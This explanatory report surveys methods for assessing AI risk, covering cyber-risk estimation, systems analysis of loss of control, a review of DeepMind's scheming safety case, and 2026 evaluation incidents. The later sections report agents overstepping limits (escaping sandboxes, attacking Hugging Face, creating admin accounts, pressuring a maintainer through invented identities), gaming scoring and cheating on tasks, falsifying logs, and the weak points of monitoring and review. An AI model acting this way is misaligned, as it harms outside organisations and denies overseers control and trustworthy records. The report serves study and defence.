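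The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers without useful AI. They used figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the trade press, mostly from before attackers widely used AI. A specialist reviewed each model. To estimate the probability of success, they divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and kept only the steps where failure would stop the attack. They then multiplied the steps' probabilities, each conditional on success at the previous step.

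No records exist for attackers with much better AI, so these estimates come from judgement. For one scenario, ransomware against a small business, nine security experts estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then repeat them. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value.

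That single scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's post explaining the method. To scale up the method, Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make estimates in the roles of five experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the method multiplies these estimates together, the human experts' predicted increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

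In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated risk, and no single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They linked every factor to one of two 40-task benchmarks, neither of which tests social engineering, and they held defences constant while attackers improved. They also have not checked their risk models against real incidents, which would be difficult. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, calculates that if cybercrime costs nearly $500 billion a year, a rise of about 20% due to AI would add around $100 billion. Even a rise that large might not show up in the data, because victims under-report cybercrime and its definitions keep changing.

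SaferAI defends the use of rough numerical estimates with an example from nuclear power. In 1975, the US nuclear regulator published WASH-1400, the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the study, and in 1979 the regulator rejected part of its findings. But the study had already found that seemingly minor events contributed most to the risk, and the Three Mile Island accident that year developed from such events. Because the study's assumptions were explicit, reviewers could also dispute and improve them one at a time.

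A commenter on the post objects that the nuclear comparison is weak and that it would be better to ask experts directly how much damage they expect. Experts answering that question can account for attackers multiplying once an attack becomes profitable and defenders spending more as losses grow, while a fixed chain leaves both out. SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts who answer the broad question may have different scenarios in mind. The commenter's argument is stronger on accuracy, because if experts agree on every step but disagree on the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and the chain hides that disagreement. A chain is still more useful for deciding which step to defend. An evaluator could ask for both kinds of estimate and investigate any large gap between them.

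In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, survey respondents estimated the probability that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled under the assumption that AI made the ability to develop elite exploits widely available. The survey was small, and GovAI describes all its estimates as highly uncertain.

### When nothing like it has happened

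Past data help less as the event becomes more extreme. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers an attack that causes $100 billion in damage. This would take a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. Analysts can still reason about the steps of such an attack, but they can't estimate its frequency from past attacks.

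The steps leading to loss of control are also unclear. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control, for AI used within an AI developer, as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. It gives three reasons why a chain of steps with numerical probabilities doesn't work here. No agreed catalogue divides loss of control into steps, as MITRE ATT&CK does for cyberattacks. Tests of what models tend to do are too immature to supply probabilities. And although agents have got round restrictions inside AI companies, there has been no catastrophic case from which to calculate a rate.

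A record of zero events, like a run of tests without a failure, can't rule out a sizeable rate. If events occurred at an average rate of 0.6 a year, there would still be about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of seeing none in five years. The systems also changed greatly during those years. SaferAI itself is developing a more qualitative approach for loss of control.

### Losses, hazards and controllers

Carlucci and colleagues use methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing. Engineers in these industries found that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, because the components interact badly. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe how this could happen at an electricity company. Someone tampers with a manual that an AI assistant consults, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it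 because it looks like normal procedure. A test of the model alone would not cover the source of the manual or the operator's fatigue.

The main method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Carlucci and colleagues applied to a coding agent that works inside a generic AI developer. They began by listing six *losses*, which are outcomes that the people responsible for the system consider unacceptable. These include the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code.

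A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. An agent with more permissions than its task requires is a hazard even when it does no damage. Looking for hazards rather than accidents lets analysts find problems before they cause a loss.

The next step is to draw the *control structure*, a map of who or what can constrain the system, by which actions and on what feedback. A *controller* gives instructions or imposes limits, which are its *control actions*, and *feedback* is the information that comes back. The map has three controllers:

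- The safety and security team can stop the agent or replace its output with that of a trusted model.
- The software engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or stop it.
- The agent acts on the company's code by writing files and running commands.

The agent is therefore both a controller and something that others control. Every controller also acts on a picture of the current situation, and that picture can be wrong. For example, an engineer may believe an agent has lost access to a database when a saved credential still lets it in.

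Last, the analysts look for *unsafe control actions*, which create a hazard in a particular context. There are four kinds: a controller fails to act when it should, acts when it shouldn't, acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or continues too long. Stopping the agent can itself be unsafe. If the safety team interrupts it after it has deleted an old configuration but before it has written the new one, the company is left without a configuration.

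### One hazard from start to finish

One of the eight hazards is that the safeguards don't match the model's capability or autonomy. Suppose a company designs its alerts and reviews for a coding agent that stops for instructions every few minutes, then upgrades the underlying model to one that works alone for hours. The hazard exists as soon as the company makes the upgrade, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

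The analysts turn the hazard into constraints on the system. The safeguards must always match or exceed what the model can do. If they fall short, the company must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model. If losses have occurred, the company must halt the model, audit everything the model did while the safeguards fell short, repair the damage and keep the model off until it has validated the safeguards.

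These constraints depend on someone being able to stop the agent. Carlucci and colleagues trace an unsafe control action in which the safety team stops the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. A *loss scenario* is a chain of causes that explains how this could happen. In one scenario, the team sees that it must act, but the approval procedure takes too long. In another, the warning sits in a queue. In both, the stop comes too late even if the monitor flags the right session, the team makes the right decision and the stop command works.

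An agent can take many actions during the delay. Carlucci and colleagues cite a figure from OpenAI of about 30 minutes between an interaction and its review. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 180 in that time. A more accurate monitor wouldn't help if its warnings still took half an hour to reach anyone. The constraints that Carlucci and colleagues give for a related hazard suggest slowing the agent down or holding back its output until the reviewers have caught up.

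### Missing owners and gradual drift

STPA produced about 250 loss scenarios, which Carlucci and colleagues grouped into 35 types. In some, monitoring happens too late or procedures are too slow. In others, reviewers trust an agent because it has done well before, or controllers each assume that someone else is watching.

The second method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), looks for gaps in a description of how a system is supposed to work. No AI developer publishes such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues assembled one from companies' safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards, and from current law. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Four important controls had no named owner:

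- keeping the policy on the model's access to sensitive resources up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting incidents to the regulator

The documents also describe sandboxes, access controls, lists of permitted commands and automatic security tests in some detail, but they don't say who writes the rules these mechanisms enforce. Even a sandbox that works perfectly gives little protection if its rules allow too much. The documents name an executive who can authorise internal use of a model before a full audit, but no one who can reduce its use. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have assigned these jobs without saying so publicly. A regulator could find out by asking each company who holds them.

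With the third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), they asked how a well-designed system could deteriorate through ordinary work. Two of the four patterns they found were the abrupt mismatch after a model upgrade and a slow drift in all the controls at once, as staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that never catch anything and keep the same review rules while the volume of code grows. If three independent checks each miss 10% of faults, together they miss 0.1%. If each drifts to missing 20%, together they miss 0.8%, eight times as many, though no single check looks much worse.

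In a third pattern, the agent's code and tests gradually fill the company's codebase, so the agent's habits become the standard by which others judge its later work. The fourth pattern concerns the people who review the agent's work.

### People as overseers

When an agent submits code, it usually includes an explanation of what the code does. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code fits it, and may not ask what else the code does. Carlucci and colleagues expect this to affect careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. They argue from the structure of the process and have no measurements of how often it happens. A company could measure the effect by planting faults and having half its reviewers read the code before the explanation.

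Late monitoring weakens oversight further. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that examines sessions after they end, so the results may arrive when the code is already part of the product, and the reviewer will have had to approve it without them.

OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, according to the same study, which sounds like nearly complete protection. But coverage is only the first link in another chain. Suppose the monitor flags 80% of harmful sessions, a filter passes half of those on to people, the reviewers recognise 90% of the ones they see, and half of their decisions come in time. People then prevent

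0.999 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 18%

of the harm. Complete coverage would make no visible difference, but timely decisions would double the figure to 36%. In the chain for misuse, the 0.1 for passing safeguards is a summary of details like these. An evaluator who hasn't mapped the control structure has little basis for choosing it.

### What the maps can't settle

Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public documents. This limits FRAM in particular, which is meant for observing how people actually work, because they could describe only how the companies say the work happens. They haven't confirmed that any of the hazards they identified occurs in practice. FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do the job properly, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

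They also admit that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They used language models to generate and group the loss scenarios, which may have skewed the selection. Both limitations make the results a poor basis for claiming that a company has found every hazard. They matter less for a single finding, such as whether anyone has the authority to pause a model, because a company can check that directly.

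The larger limitation is that the analysis doesn't rank the hazards. Carlucci and colleagues left out estimates of likelihood and severity because there is too little public evidence to make them. A safety team with a budget for two improvements would have a long list of problems but no guide to which ones to fix. The team's own records could supply some of the missing numbers, such as the time from alert to intervention, the number of permission exceptions and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers publish summaries of these figures in their safety reports and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

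### The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A developer has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to use a model. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind published one for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six reviewed it, each working about one day a week for three months.

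The case concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argues as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the setting in which it operates.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. It therefore couldn't cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

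This design is clever because DeepMind doesn't have to prove that the model has good aims, which nobody knows how to do. It only has to show that the model lacks at least one of two abilities, stealth and situational awareness. If DeepMind were 90% sure that each was missing, and the two judgements were independent, it could be 99% sure that at least one was missing. But the argument also depends on the first premise. If DeepMind were 70% confident in that premise, and that judgement were also independent, the argument would support its conclusion with only about 69% confidence, and even perfect tests would raise that only to 70%.

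The reviewers praised the case's clear structure, the thoughtful tests and DeepMind's decision to publish both. They found the case more explicit about its weaknesses than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model. They also had doubts about both premises and a more basic complaint.

### A system without a definition

DeepMind did not define the system it called safe, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the network alone or also its harness, memory, tools and guardrails. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. Leaving this unclear is like leaving the number of attempts out of the misuse chain.

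The reviewers drew their own map of the deployed system, with eleven components, and concluded that DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. Even if the tests correctly show that the model lacks situational awareness on its own, the other ten components could supply it through the instructions, documents and stored notes that the model receives in use.

The reviewers judged the tests themselves to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the two abilities on the tasks DeepMind designed, but weak evidence that it lacks them in deployment. A claim of inability needs an upper bound on capability, which failed tests alone can't provide. The reviewers add that DeepMind didn't rule out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging would also undermine the 99% calculation, because a model that hid one ability might well hide the other.

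### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind defends the premise about stealth by arguing that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. The reviewers found no case studies or formal threat models to support this claim, and they offer two incidents as counterexamples.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The estimated cost in the UK alone was $2 billion or more. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required exceptional skill or deception. In both cases, the change went through a privileged channel and the normal checks failed to stop it.

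The examples are weaker than they first appear. DeepMind's case doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight Capital's loss falls below that threshold. In other work, DeepMind describes severe harm as an incident that significantly harms humanity, and could argue that neither event meets that description. Both events were also accidents. They show that one bad change can do enormous damage, but a saboteur would still have to find such a change and get it approved.

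They do suggest that ordinary oversight does not reliably catch dangerous changes. A saboteur whose change looks like an honest mistake may need much less stealth than DeepMind assumes. Agents also make far more changes than a person can. If one routine change in a million accidentally caused an outage like CrowdStrike's, an engineer making 500 changes a year would cause one every 2,000 years on average, and a fleet of agents making 5,000 a day would cause almost two a year.

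DeepMind's top-level claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. The claim does not mention scheming. DeepMind clarified it before the review began, and the reviewers understood the broad wording to be intentional, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. On that reading, the incidents are directly relevant, even if DeepMind were to object that accidents are outside a case about scheming. DeepMind could also comment on a draft of the review.

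The reviewers may have held the case to too high a standard. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they applied the standard for a deployment decision. DeepMind may also have system maps and hazard analyses that it didn't publish. The reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind. Their criticisms also aren't fully independent of the other work on these methods. Two of the reviewers worked on the analysis of the coding agent, and Stephen Barrett, who led the review, helped build SaferAI's cyber models.

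Any safety case can also become outdated. DeepMind's safety case covers the model's immediate successors for about four months, and the review alone took three months. Developers are also working to improve abilities such as planning and awareness of context, which make a model more useful but weaken the argument that it is not capable enough to cause harm. The reviewers therefore recommend that a safety case list the events that would invalidate it, such as a model update, a new harness or a wider group of users.

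## When autonomous agents change the system being tested

People change a system when they update its model, give it a new harness or open it to a wider group of users. An agent can also change the system it belongs to, for example by opening an account, taking over a tool or getting help from another agent. In several cybersecurity tests between April and July 2026, agents did such things without the testers' permission. How much an agent can change the system depends on its autonomy.

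### Who decides what

*Autonomy* is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each step. The system may choose the goal, the steps and when to stop, or a person may make any of these choices. Autonomy also depends on what the system may do without approval. The table compares two ways a company could run the same coding agent.

| | Supervised repair | Unattended maintenance |
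|---|---|---|
| Goal | An employee names the fault | The agent picks faults from an error log |
| Steps | The agent proposes them and the employee approves each one | The agent chooses them |
| Stopping | The employee decides | The agent decides, within a budget |
| Allowed without approval | Reading files | Changing files, installing packages, merging patches |

The model is equally capable in both columns. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) therefore treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, which the model, the user and the product shape together. The study covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the public API that other companies' software uses to call Anthropic's models.

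Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code turns, meaning how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably contributed to it. Turn length is only a rough measure of autonomy, though. A model that works twice as fast would cut a 40-minute turn to 20 minutes without giving anyone more control over the agent.

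Anthropic also looked at how people supervise the agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in. Someone who counted only approvals would conclude that oversight had weakened. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, and a count of interruptions doesn't show whether users stepped in soon enough.

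Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests on its public API belong to the same session, so it had Claude classify 998,481 individual tool calls. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper limit because Claude sometimes misclassified calls as having human involvement. Human involvement was lower on highly complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%).

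Counting calls gives long tasks more weight than short ones. Suppose nine agents each make 10 calls on one task, with a person approving every call, and a tenth agent makes 910 calls on its task without supervision. A person supervises 90% of the tasks but only 9% of the calls. An analyst needs data from whole sessions to find out how many agents run unsupervised. A model provider also can't see any review that a customer carries out later. Anthropic has studied about 400,000 complete sessions from about 235,000 people, but all came from Claude Code.

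### Four assumptions

The methods for comparing models and harnesses, for measuring reliability and for mapping controls all make assumptions about the system:

- Its parts are known. A crossed design compares named models in named harnesses, so nothing else should be contributing to the score.
- Its boundary stays put. Whatever the agent can affect at the end of a run was on the tester's list at the start.
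- Its runs are separate. Nothing that happens in one attempt changes another, which is what allows testers to calculate a margin of error from repeated runs.
- People intervene at known points. A reviewer approves the patch, or a monitor stops the run, at the place the control structure gives for it.

These assumptions are reasonable for a model that answers questions and for most agents on short tasks. The best evidence of how the assumptions can fail comes from a test in which all of them failed at once.

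### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, with no open route to the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that some agents began leaving one another messages in a shared internal software service on July 8. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

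About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they gained access to some of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, so that they could pass without solving the tasks.

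The agents also organised themselves. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received assignments that traced back to the same agent. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. METR judges that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time.

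OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation and could redact confidential information. The two agreed on the questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, and reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where METR notes it in the text. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

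### When runs are not separate

Suppose a tester gives 1,200 agents one task each and 30% succeed. If the runs are independent, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 2.6 points. If all the agents are in contact and the correlation between any two results is ρ, the test is only as informative as a smaller number of independent runs:

effective runs = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With n = 1,200, a correlation of 0.01 leaves about 92 effective runs and a margin of about 9 points, while a correlation of 0.1 leaves about 10 and a margin of nearly 30 points. Agents in contact with each other can behave very similarly. When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined the attack.

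The average changes too. Suppose a shortcut works on every task, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Without contact, 1,200 agents will produce about one success between them, a rate of 0.1%. If the agent that finds the shortcut tells all the others, there is a

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

chance that all 1,200 succeed, and a 30% chance that none does. With 120 agents, the chance of universal success is only about 11%. The score then depends on how many agents the tester launched at once, which a budget of tokens per attempt leaves out.

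Evaluators usually rerun a test to check for chance variation, but this fails if the second batch of agents can find what the first left behind. Something similar happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

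Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 11% to 35%. But AISI explains that the 19 actions were not separate incidents. Most came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and other material that an earlier one had left online. If one agent started the behavior and the others continued it using what they found, the nine runs are closer to one independent event than to nine. Repeating the test with everything wiped between runs might produce far fewer such runs.

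### Parts and boundaries that moved

While cleaning up after the incident, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. The agents had also been working through someone else's cloud machine. None of this was part of the harness OpenAI had set up. A results table that named the model and the harness would have described the system correctly on July 7 but not four days later.

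People can also become part of the system. In the most serious case at AISI, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused, but if they had agreed, a test meant to measure an agent working alone would have included a person's help.

The three organisations lost control of the boundary in different ways. OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the shared software service. AISI had opened the boundary itself, and its agents never tried to break out of their sandbox. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment, left the models with internet access that Anthropic had told them they didn't have.

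Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. In one of these runs, the model published software that ran on 15 real computers within about an hour. Through one of them, it got into the systems of a security company it hadn't known existed. Neither the tester nor the agent could have listed in advance all the systems the agent would reach.

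Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't a failure rate. Four of the six hit the same organisation because the fictional company in that test shared its name with a real website. The total is also a poor denominator because a model that can reach its intended target has little reason to look for another.

A larger budget makes an agent more likely to move the boundary of the system being tested. OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the message board. Testers have good reason to use a large budget when they want to find the most a model can do, but it also gives the model more opportunity to leave the system they are trying to measure.

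### People who intervened late or by chance

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents were getting onto the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were communicating through the shared service, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The service broke down under the agents' activity on July 4. OpenAI took it offline the next day, closed the gaps it knew about and resumed cyber testing on July 7. The breach of Hugging Face began on July 11, and OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to it on July 20.

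Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response. On June 27, the alert reached the right people and they traced it to the right run. A map of the controls would have shown nothing missing at that point. The judgement failed because nobody had decided beforehand that messages between supposedly isolated agents were a reason to stop a test.

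AISI contained the incident within about an hour of noticing a problem, but the unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier. The project's maintainer had prevented the worst outcome, and AISI's plan for the test didn't include a maintainer. A tester who recorded only that the attack failed would wrongly credit the test's safeguards for the effect of the maintainer's caution.

The earliest of the three incidents at Anthropic happened in April, and the company found them in late July. It managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

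### Faulty tests or a moving boundary

Many of these failures look like ordinary test-setup mistakes that better isolation would fix. Anthropic takes roughly this view of its own incidents, because its models treated their environment as a simulation and were doing the task it had set. All three organisations had switched off safeguards that customers' systems normally have. Impossible or misconfigured tasks also led agents to take approaches that nobody had intended. AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

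The best evidence for this reading is an experiment that OpenAI ran afterwards. OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the same model ran with the harness and general instructions that OpenAI uses in its products.

The result is preliminary, though, and even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. If the rate fell from 10% to 0.1%, there would still be about 100 cases in 100,000 runs, and if agents can communicate, one agent's discovery can spread to the others.

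OpenAI closed the known gaps in isolation on July 5 and 6, but by July 8 agents had found a new way to exchange messages. The research model had been in training while agents were using the earlier message board, and OpenAI thinks that training reinforced the habit. Cleaning up the test would not remove that habit. At AISI, some agents went beyond their task even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it as intended.

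Isolation does not solve this problem for many deployed agents, because their owners deliberately give them internet access, accounts and colleagues. This is the strongest argument for the rival interpretation, which holds that an agent able to recruit tools, accounts, people or other agents has no fixed boundary to measure.

That reading goes too far if taken literally, because the agents did face limits. Hugging Face cut off their access to its systems on July 13. Several agents tried to erase the record of what they had already done, but METR found no case in which one succeeded. The newest of the three Anthropic models stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real, though one case is weak evidence. OpenAI could not have identified these limits from its own description of the test.

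The faulty set-ups probably explain why agents did so much damage in these tests. For measurement, it is safer to assume that the system's boundary can move, and to treat any statement about that boundary as a finding that somebody has to check and date.

### Measuring what an agent can reach

One solution is to define the system as everything the agent can read or change, directly or indirectly. The tester lists the agent's tools, then whatever each of those can contact, and continues until the list stops growing. For example, a coding agent may have no internet access but be able to fetch packages from a company store. If the store downloads from the internet and the company's other agents also use it, the agent can indirectly reach both the internet and those agents. OpenAI now bars both direct and indirect internet access in its high-risk tests.

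Such a list contains only known connections, but the route out of OpenAI's sandbox relied on an unknown flaw. The tester should therefore note which limits depend on a control working, and then attack those controls. OpenAI is developing automated tests of this kind that use its own models.

An agent's reach is also a poor way to define what a score covers, because an agent with a web browser and an email account can reach much of the world, and a score can't cover all of that. It makes more sense to keep two lists: a short one of the parts whose performance the score describes, and a longer one of everything the agent could affect, which the tester has to watch.

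### Testing the group as one system

Where agents could be in contact, a tester can treat each group as a single unit. The test might use ten sealed groups of 120 agents instead of 1,200 single agents, which gives a sample size of ten. In the shortcut example, about one group in nine would find the shortcut. The tester would see one group score 100% and the rest score near zero, and would not mistake the result for a modest average ability.

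Testing agents in groups costs far more per result. As with planned teams of agents, nobody can test every possible group, and it may be hard to predict the right group size for a test from how a company will use the agents. A cheaper check is to run the same tasks twice, first with one agent at a time in a freshly wiped environment and then with all the agents at once. A difference larger than the usual variation between reruns would suggest that contact between agents affects the results. The check is worth doing whenever agents share a service, even one not meant to carry messages.

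### Recording every action

Good records made it possible to reconstruct the July attack. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and estimates that these captured just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. It traced nearly all the messages in a sample to the agents that wrote them.

Agents can tamper with such records. METR found that agents had falsified the record of a tool's output in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. All these cases were small and obvious tests of the technique. OpenAI, however, reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts conflict unless those logs differ from the transcripts that METR received. Either way, the tester has to keep the record where the agent can't reach it, and so needs the list of what the agent can reach before deciding where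 to store it.

A record is also only useful if someone reads it. Anthropic had held evidence of its earliest incident since April, and it identified all three within about a day of starting to look. Reading the records can also take a lot of work. METR used about $400,000 worth of model time on a single incident and had to leave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents overlooked a large amount of data in one case and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets in another. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reviewing.

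Monitoring during the test would catch problems sooner. OpenAI says that its current system, which reads models' reasoning and actions as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it made that judgement after the event, when it knew what to look for. Its new rules may matter as much as the software. Staff who receive a serious alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and unauthorised coordination between runs will be one trigger for escalation. Under those rules, the alert of June 27 would probably have stopped the test.

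Complete records are harder to assemble outside the laboratory. The model provider, the company that built the agent and the owners of the services it uses may each hold only part of the record, and joining the parts could expose customers' private data. Anthropic asks for methods to link requests into sessions while protecting privacy.

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. AISI and Anthropic were both discussing such a review with METR when they disclosed their own incidents. The published explanations of why the agents acted as they did in those two incidents come from the organisations that ran the tests.

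## What a test score shows about an autonomous agent

Most buyers and regulators never read an agent's logs. They see a score, such as 90% of tasks completed, and infer that the agent will do about as well in use. This inference has four premises:

- A pass means that the agent did the task as the testers intended.
- The test tasks are as long and as hard as the tasks in use.
- The agent behaves in use as it does in the test.
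- The testers ran the agent often enough to reveal failures that would matter at the scale of use.

Running the same test more often gives a larger sample, but it does nothing for the other three premises.

### How METR measures task length

The best-known score for autonomous agents is METR's *time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

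P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the horizon, β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the standard model of capability. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%.

Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon and β is 0.6. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the model's chance of success is σ(−1.2), or about 23%. On the same curve, the model completes 24-minute tasks 80% of the time, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about 36 seconds or less. A company that needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100 would therefore learn very little from the two-hour figure. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons, because measuring those would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the results.

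The horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success on a particular task at its horizon isn't always close to 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

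### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates, depending on how it scored cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

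The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, the scoring rule makes as much difference as about a year and a half of progress.

METR counts it as cheating when a model gets a better result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol revealed a task's secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness.

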